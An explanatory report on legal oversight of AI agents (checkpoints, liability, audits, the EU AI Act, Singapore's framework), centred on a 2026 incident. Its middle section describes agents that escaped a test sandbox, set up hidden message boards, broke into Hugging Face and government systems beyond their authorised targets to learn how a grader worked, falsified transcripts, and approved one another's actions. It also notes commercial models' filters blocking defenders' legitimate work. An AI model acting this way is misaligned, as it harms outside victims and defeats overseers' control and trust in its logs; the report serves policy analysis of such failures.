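# Human checkpoints, liability and outside audit as legal requirements for AI agents

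## What AI agents are, and why testing them in advance is not enough

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or a payment service. An agent can do harm directly, by spending money, deleting files or breaking into a computer, whereas a chatbot does harm mostly when a person acts on what it writes. Developers test their models before release, but testing does not determine who can stop an agent while it works, who pays when it injures somebody, or who outside the company checks the company's claims about it. Governments and companies have begun to respond with binding requirements that cover human approval before certain steps, liability for damage, and outside audits.

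### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in response to an input. The model can only write on its own, so the company building the agent adds ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model the user's goal and a description of the available tools. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one tool, such as a flight search. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, a time limit is reached, or a person stops it.

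AI agents differ from older automation mainly in that nobody specifies their sequence of actions beforehand. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues gave the example of a user who wants help baking a chocolate cake that evening. The agent works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. They declined to draw a sharp line between agents and other systems. They considered a system more "agentic" when it can reach harder goals, work in more complicated surroundings, adapt better to the unexpected and operate with less supervision.

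To count agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a product only if it could do most of a task without continuous input, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and handle new or loosely worded tasks. It also set conditions on availability and commercial importance, and 30 products qualified at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and thirteen automated office work for businesses. Nearly all ran on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a weakness in one model can affect many products at once.

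### The chain of parties

The developer builds the underlying model. The deployer is the business or public body that puts an agent into use and chooses its tools and standing instructions. The user gives the agent a task. One company can hold two of these roles. Companies can also share a role. For example, when an app maker builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's model and OpenAI's tool-running service, Shavit and colleagues count both as deployers.

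An agent can also harm people who don't use it. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a user in Australia asked his agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took away another person's place. The loss was small, but that person had not chosen the agent or its settings.

It is seldom obvious which of the other parties should be held responsible for such a loss. Shavit and colleagues imagined a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers too late for a refund that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The deployer could have blocked purchases without explicit approval. The user could have kept the authority to make purchases, and even the airline could have required confirmation from a human buyer.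 Each can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case someone who could not reasonably have prevented the loss has to pay for it. Shavit and colleagues concluded that at least one person or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, though they left open which one.

Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent receives the user's request, splits it into subtasks and hands these to specialised agents, often from different companies. Srinivasan argues that the liability rules now in preparation are still written for a single agent. Open models, which a developer releases for others to build on, also make liability harder to assign. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model and runs it on a cloud provider's computers. If the agent harms another company, the business, the cloud provider or the developer might have to pay.

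### What assessment before release leaves open

Assessment, which means testing or evaluating a system to learn what it can do and how it behaves, can show real improvement. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, describes a test the company built after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to act on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the trials. However, on September 9 OpenAI added a caution to the model's technical report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

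One reason for the caution is that an agent's behaviour depends on tools and permissions that other people add later. The same model poses a different risk with access to a calendar than with access to a company's bank account, and Shavit and colleagues conceded that a developer cannot guarantee a model's behaviour to businesses further down the supply chain. Users can also grant a permission by accident. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler logged OpenAI's agent Operator into an online grocery account, which gave it access to his payment details. Operator spent $31.43 on eggs without his authorisation. OpenAI had already cleared the agent for limited public release, with a safeguard that should have prevented irreversible actions without express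 permission.

There is little public evidence about finished agents, as opposed to the models inside them. Only four of the 30 products in the index came with safety evaluations specific to the agent, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. They recorded what companies disclose and ran no tests of their own, so the companies may have done testing that they did not publish. Even so, a deployer or an injured person can rarely find out what anyone tested.

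Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and that errors are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. The chance of getting all *n* steps right is then 0.95ⁿ. For ten steps that is about 60%, so about four runs in ten contain at least one mistake. To raise the ten-step figure to 95%, the agent must get each step right about 99.5% of the time. At that rate, it would still complete a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time.

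Real errors are probably not independent. One misread instruction may spoil several steps of the same run, so failures bunch together and more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts. An agent can also sometimes read an error message and repair the step. The 60% is therefore an illustration, but it explains why a good score on single actions is weak evidence about performance on a long task. Shavit and colleagues mention a deployer who tested a troubleshooting agent's information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. Such tests do not show whether the agent will combine these parts reliably. The researchers advised testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to actual use, and expected that some events would still be too rare or too odd to simulate.

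Close imitation matters more because models increasingly show signs of recognising a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) recorded more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better during it. But testers who cannot rule out that it does have to treat a clean result as evidence of how the model behaves when tested, which may not carry over to ordinary work.

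Even a flawless test does not oblige anyone to act on its findings. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which a finding did lead to a repair. SecureBio, an outside group that tested the model for biological misuse, received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the separate filtering system switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in that test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Nothing in the assessment compelled OpenAI to make the repair, and an assessor cannot hold back a release unless a law or contract gives it that power.

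### Checkpoints, liability and audit

A checkpoint is a point at which an agent, or a company developing one, must stop until a named person or body approves the next step. A "human in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, whereas a "human on the loop" watches and can intervene while the system acts without waiting. Shavit and colleagues recommended requiring approval for actions such as large, irreversible financial transactions, and keeping a ledger that the user can read afterwards for actions that are easier to undo. They also suggested that an agent should periodically "time out" until a human renews its authority, and that users should be able to shut it down at any moment, along with any agents it has started.

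They also saw that the person approving may not understand what the action will lead to, and that someone with many requests to approve gives each one little thought. An agent might also get round a prohibition by permitted means, for instance by emailing someone and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. The egg purchase was a cruder failure, since the transaction went through without the permission that the safeguard should have required.

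Liability makes somebody pay for harm after it happens. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) observes that AI decisions, like human ones, are imperfect, so wider use inevitably brings some harm, and considers whether developers and deployers should bear the cost. The prospect of paying also gives them a reason to prevent harm, and the strength of that reason depends on the type of liability. Under negligence, they pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care, and the injured person normally has to prove that failure. Under strict liability, they pay whether or not they took reasonable care. Product liability covers harm caused by a defect in a product, and in many legal systems the injured person need not show that the maker was careless. Haykel notes that American courts have typically classed software as a service, which has kept most of it outside product liability.

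Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current US law to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, a claimant must prove negligence, and Haykel lists several obstacles to doing so. With several companies in the chain, the claimant must show that a particular defendant caused the harm, and often that the defendant could have foreseen it. No settled standard of reasonable care yet exists for building or running an agent. The claimant's own fault can also defeat the claim. In four states and the District of Columbia, a person who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing, and 33 states bar recovery once the claimant's share of the fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. A user like Fowler, who had logged the agent into his own account, could lose a claim under these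 rules.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is less pessimistic about proving fault. Lior told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without detailed access to the underlying data. That reasoning suits accidents with an obvious wrong, but it helps less when the harm came from many ordinary-looking steps or when the dispute is about which company's software made the error.

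Audits can take place before an AI agent is released, while it is in use and after an incident. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines whether a company's claims or conduct meet a stated standard. An auditor must decide whether the company complied, whereas an assessor may simply report what they find. Auditors can check that the promised approvals really take place, and Haykel argues that openness about leading companies' safety practices would give courts a measure of reasonable care. Haykel also warns that advances in the most capable models may make safeguards obsolete within weeks or a few months, so an audit's verdict may be out of date before its term ends.

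"Auditable liability", a descriptive phrase rather than a legal term, combines liability with outside audit. It means liability backed by records that let an outsider establish what the agent did and who was responsible. Without such records, an injured person may have a good claim but no way to prove it, which is the argument for a legal duty to keep logs.

### Origins of the proposals

Many of these measures were proposed before agents were in wide use. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues described the models of the day as able to complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Besides approval, ledgers and shutdown, they proposed that a second AI system monitor the first, and that each agent carry an identifier, comparable to a business registration, that would let a third party trace its user. Anonymity would remain possible in many circumstances, but a bank could demand the identifier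 before dealing with the agent. They were writing for a company that sells such models, and they offered the practices as building blocks for an agreed baseline, without taking a firm position on how the law should distribute accountability.

Academic proposals followed within weeks. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt observed that developers can design agents to record their own activities automatically and in detail, which is more than an employer can expect of a human agent. But in the published version of the article, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies when one person acts for another, will work for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Kolt concludes that visibility and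 liability will need new technical and legal infrastructure.

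## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an environment the company had built to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had built the models, set their tasks and run the computers. No customer had deployed the agents, and no user had given them a task. This leaves little of the usual doubt about which company was responsible and makes it easier to see what a checkpoint, a liability rule or an audit could have done.

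### The test and the early warnings

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a piece of software. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that the software protects. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It switched off the filters that block hacking in its public products to measure the most that the models could do. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. Artifactory had its own connection to the internet, and the agents shared it.

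Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, an agent in a training run on May 12 left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and these grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had intended. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI conceded in a shorter account published the same day as the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that an internal team had seen both message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May.

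On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents caused an Artifactory outage. Responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and replaced it with a clean copy, which also erased the messages. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

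### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

By the end of July 8, the agents had found a new route to the internet and set up a new message board. On July 9, they took over a test application that another organisation was running on the cloud provider Modal, and used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems. In under 13 hours, they went from a single machine process to administrator-level access across several clusters of computers. According to OpenAI, the agents' actions included running code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloading four private code repositories.

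According to Fortune (2026), the whole attack ran from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's own infrastructure began on July 11. Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, through a combination of signals in the security alerts that it sorts with language models. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company reported that an autonomous agent system had broken in over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. It had found no tampering with the public models on its site. It had informed law enforcement but could not say whose agents they were or which model powered them. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so the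 staff used an open model on their own computers.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI's alarm came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and concerned agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's research network. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise cited sources who said OpenAI took a week to notice.

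In that first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, but also said that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The later timeline supports that claim only if "this anomalous activity" means the July 19 activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI also called the more capable of the two models "pre-release" in the statement, and added a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for release. Neither wording was necessarily deliberate, since the investigation had barely begun, but outsiders could not check either one at the time.

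### METR's inquiry

OpenAI let in outside investigators at the end of July. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate, to analyse the material.

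The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

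The agents broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how a grader would check their answers. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the weakness that the agent must use doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents there had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed.

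OpenAI at first described the agents' aim as stealing test solutions. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the grader and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators warned that they had not had time to check these classifications closely and that the two motives were often hard to separate.

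Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. A few declined to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% joined.

Some of the records are unreliable. The agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This matters for any liability scheme that relies on logs, because an agent with access to its own log can falsify the evidence.

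METR described other limits to its inquiry. There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't notice them lying but wasn't confident that it would have. It couldn't run the main research model itself or search OpenAI's systems directly, although OpenAI supplied further data when asked.

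OpenAI also defined the scope. The agreed period began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. This is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the scope as July 7 to 13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove from the text any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the text indicates otherwise.

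### The disclosures that followed

The wider pattern began to emerge within two weeks. On September 7, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into another message board and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks.

A more serious case occurred in Australia. On June 18, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines during an internal test broke into a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files but no individual medical records. OpenAI first contacted the government about the breach on September 10, twelve weeks later, in an email to a general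 mailbox, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила уряди про злами, які здійснили її ШІ-агенти* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI apologised on September 29 for its handling of the matter, Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

*OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) names the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department as targets during testing. "Infiltrated" may be too strong for some of these. According to InternetUA, OpenAI says its models took information from the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, but that it found no unauthorised access there. By then, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside organisations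 that its agents might have affected.

Agents from other developers have behaved in similar ways. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents that involved other companies' agents.

### Where a checkpoint could have stood

Shavit and colleagues recommended that users or deployers approve an agent's riskier actions, but in this attack there was no user or deployer to ask. Any checkpoint had to be within OpenAI, whose staff could have halted the work on two recorded occasions.

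On June 27, responders who had by then connected the alarm to ExploitGym and the message board let the run continue. On July 7, METR recounts, OpenAI approved restarting the experiments after the administrator-level break-in. A kind of human checkpoint therefore already existed, and the tests passed it. The people in charge of the response did not have the late-May observations in front of them. A legal duty to obtain a signature before restarting would probably have changed nothing unless it also required OpenAI to show those observations to whoever signed.

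OpenAI has since written stricter rules. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI had ranked the June 27 alert among the most severe, this rule would probably have stopped the run, since responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. The company has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Because these measures are voluntary, OpenAI can relax them.

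People could not practically have approved each action. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and the main board alone received an average of almost ten messages and files a minute over five days. The agents had also reached the internet through a service for installing software, bypassing the tools where a person would have expected to give permission.

OpenAI proposes automated review instead. It estimates that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary experiments, a second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Both estimates are conjecture about past events, and OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved its monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only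 if somebody acts on it, and the right people received the June 27 alert but did not act.

The agents had their own approval procedure, in which they posted words such as HOLD, VETO and GO. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. In a case METR found, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead. An agent that has learned to pause for permission is therefore not much safer if it accepts permission from another agent. The checkpoint has to be in software that the agent cannot alter, and the approval has to come from a person whose identity that software can verify.

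### Whom Hugging Face could sue

The obvious defendant is OpenAI, which built, ran and supervised the agents. Hugging Face would not have to separate the developer's responsibility from the deployer's, as the victims of most agents would. It could conceivably also sue JFrog, whose software contained the flaws, though OpenAI chose to put that software between the agents and the internet.

A right to compensation, however, is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the responsible company. Hugging Face knew on July 16 that agents had attacked it, but for about a week it did not know whose they were and so had nobody to sue. The Australian government did not learn of its breach from OpenAI for almost three months. In both cases, the victim could identify the company only because OpenAI investigated and then came forward.

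The published record would help Hugging Face considerably in a negligence claim. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, and OpenAI's later review found that agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month. OpenAI restarted the tests within days of a serious break-in, and it admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI could answer that it had tested its sandbox, repaired the flaws it knew about in early July, and then faced attacks through previously unknown flaws. It could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault because of weaknesses in its systems. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these arguments.

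Strict liability would make most of that dispute irrelevant, and two US bills written after the incident differ on whether to impose it. Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI had never sold the main model to anyone. US hacking law is also difficult to apply because it depends on intent, and no person at OpenAI directed the attack.

Hugging Face may also prefer not to sue. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the July 21 statement, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. Smaller victims include the organisation whose application on Modal became a staging post and the people whose exposed credentials the agents used. They have less to gain from such a relationship, but their claims may also be smaller.

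### What an auditor could have seen beforehand

An auditor who examined only OpenAI's released products would have missed most of this. The research model that drove the attack was never going on sale, so a rule requiring an audit before release would not have covered it.

Between May 26 and July 7, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal operations could have found the notes in Artifactory, learned that an internal team had seen some of the activity, and, from June 27, read a security alert with a written finding attached. The auditor would only have needed to ask whether reports from one team reached the people who decided on restarts, not to discover an unknown software flaw. The monitoring that OpenAI ran on many of its training runs did not cover its hacking tests, which the auditor could also have learned by asking.

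An auditor might not have asked these questions in time. The window was only six weeks, so a yearly visit could easily have fallen outside it. An auditor with continuous access to incident records would have had a better chance, but might still have reached the same judgement as OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw the evidence on June 27 and did not think it serious enough to stop the run.

METR's investigation after the event gives some idea of what outsiders can learn with good access and what a voluntary arrangement leaves out. METR's time on site grew from two days to six because it pointed out gaps in its data and OpenAI agreed to fill them. But METR paid little attention to the decisions of June 27 and July 7 because the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and security response. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected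 some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stood by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would not need to be invited, but its independence would still depend on who selects and pays it.

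## Human oversight rules in the EU and Singapore

The rules that let OpenAI's staff halt a test were the company's own, and it could change them at will. The European Union has passed a law that requires human oversight of AI systems used for certain purposes, but this requirement does not apply yet. A Singaporean government agency has published detailed advice on where to place human checkpoints for AI agents, whatever their use.

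### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, imposes many duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Many of these duties fall on the provider. The Act defines a provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An agent's provider is therefore often not the company that developed the underlying model. For example, a firm that builds a hiring agent on one of OpenAI's models and sells it under its own brand is the agent's provider.

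The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the oversight rules as they have stood since July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For an agent, foreseeable misuse might include a user granting more access than they meant to, as Geoffrey Fowler did when he logged Operator into a grocery account.

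Paragraph 3 leaves the choice of oversight measures fairly open, but they must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a hiring agent could include a screen that holds every rejection until a recruiter releases it, or tell employers in the instructions to arrange such a review themselves.

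Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
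- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

The last two abilities are harder to provide for an agent than for a program that only gives advice. A recruiter can ignore a program's score but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent. Stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments may leave some suppliers paid and others unpaid, so the provider has to work out beforehand what a safe stopping state would be.

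The wording on automation bias is mild because it requires only awareness, and a person can be aware that people trust machines too much and still approve whatever the machine proposes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight is effective. A checklist could confirm that the screen displays a warning about over-reliance, but only a trial, such as one that plants errors among the agent's proposals, could show whether the overseers notice them.

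Paragraphs 1 to 4 do not require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop, who watches and can step in, may be enough. Only paragraph 5 creates a checkpoint that requires prior approval, and it concerns remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats two verifications as disproportionate, so legislators can remove the second check in fields where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

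### The deployer's duty to appoint competent people

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' duties for high-risk systems. Deployers must use these systems according to their instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the necessary support.

The first of these duties gives the provider's instructions legal force. If the instructions require a recruiter to review each rejection, an employer who skips the review breaks Article 26, even though Article 14 doesn't mention rejections.

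Companies may be tempted to meet the second duty only on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, reports that teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart shows who holds a post, but not whether that person has learned how the system fails, is allowed to stop it without first asking a manager, or will receive the information they need. OpenAI's leaders lacked such information during the July outage. In a company subject to Article 26, "necessary support" could plausibly include passing it on, though the Act does not spell this out.

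### Which agents the duties reach

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can be part of a product, such as a medical device or machinery, that EU safety law already regulates and that needs certification by an outside body. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

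Neither test depends on how autonomous a system is. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system falls under Annex III depends only on whether its intended purpose includes a listed use. Buying groceries is not a listed use, so Operator's purchase of eggs would not bring it under Article 14. Measuring how well a model can hack is not listed either. A program that ranks CVs is high-risk even if it never takes an action of its own. The Commission also says that adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because the reviewer does not change the system's intended purpose.

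A provider can nevertheless exempt a system with a listed use if the system does only minor work. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has finished, detect patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself, under the supervision of national authorities. It can never exempt a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their characteristics.

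In deciding whether this exemption applies, the European Commission would assess an agent's components together. If their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, the whole agentic system is high-risk, including the parts that would have been exempt by themselves. For example, a provider might divide a hiring agent into one component that extracts data from CVs, another that compares it with the job description and a third that sends emails. The provider could not then exempt any of them by claiming that at least two only do clerical work.

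General-purpose agents are harder to classify. An office agent that reads email, fills in spreadsheets and browses the web can also screen job applicants, even if its provider never intended that use. The European Commission considers such an agent high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote that use. Many office agents would therefore be high-risk unless their providers changed their sales materials.

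The Act's wording also supports a narrower reading. It defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. Article 25 also supports this reading. It presupposes that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk to begin with, because a deployer who changes such a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's duties. For IAPP, the test also includes how a company actually deploys the system, whereas the Commission wants the provider to settle the matter before the system goes on sale.

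The answer determines who has to build the controls. If the general-purpose agent is high-risk from the start, its provider must design it for oversight. If the employer made it high-risk by using it for hiring, the employer must meet a provider's obligations for software it did not write and perhaps cannot alter. The Commission's reading gives the work to the provider, which is better able to do it. But a provider can respond by consistently excluding hiring in all its materials, and an employer who uses the agent for hiring anyway must then take on a provider's obligations.

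The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the final version was planned for the end of 2026, and national authorities were expected to follow its direction from 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum met on November 16 and discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

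### The new timetable

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 for regulated products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation from the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the first original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review warned organisations not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause in EU regulation of AI, since it postpones only parts of the timetable.

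Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that AI for employment is among the uses with the December 2027 date. Under a transitional rule, the duties apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A provider that replaces its agent's underlying model every few months may soon lose the transitional exemption, if a new model counts as a significant change.

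Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the official reasons for the delay: to simplify the Act, reduce the burden on companies and deal with acknowledged problems in implementing it. Implementation had fallen behind. As Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, the Commission's classification guidelines were due by February 2, 2026. The draft appeared on May 19, and guidance on how to comply was still to follow. Under the old timetable, a provider unsure whether its agent was high-risk would have had less than eleven weeks to work that out from a draft and then redesign the product. The template that certain deployers must use to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights is also unfinished, and the Commission is taking comments on it until January 15, 2027.

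The delay harms the people these systems are used to judge. Job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for the trained overseer required by the Act, while more companies are deploying agents. Providers also have longer to bring systems to market without designing them for oversight. The draft guidelines were about three and a half months late, which does not by itself explain a 16-month delay.

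The delay is easier to defend for some duties than for others. A provider of a general-purpose agent had good reason to ask for guidance before redesigning it. An employer using a CV-ranking system had much less reason, because Annex III explicitly lists the analysis and filtering of job applications. The employer can choose a competent person, train them and let them overrule the ranking without technical guidance. The Omnibus postpones this employer duty along with the harder ones.

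### Singapore's advice on checkpoints

Singapore has addressed agents in much more detail, but its framework is voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 22 and called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The ministry's agency for the digital industry, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), wrote the framework and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

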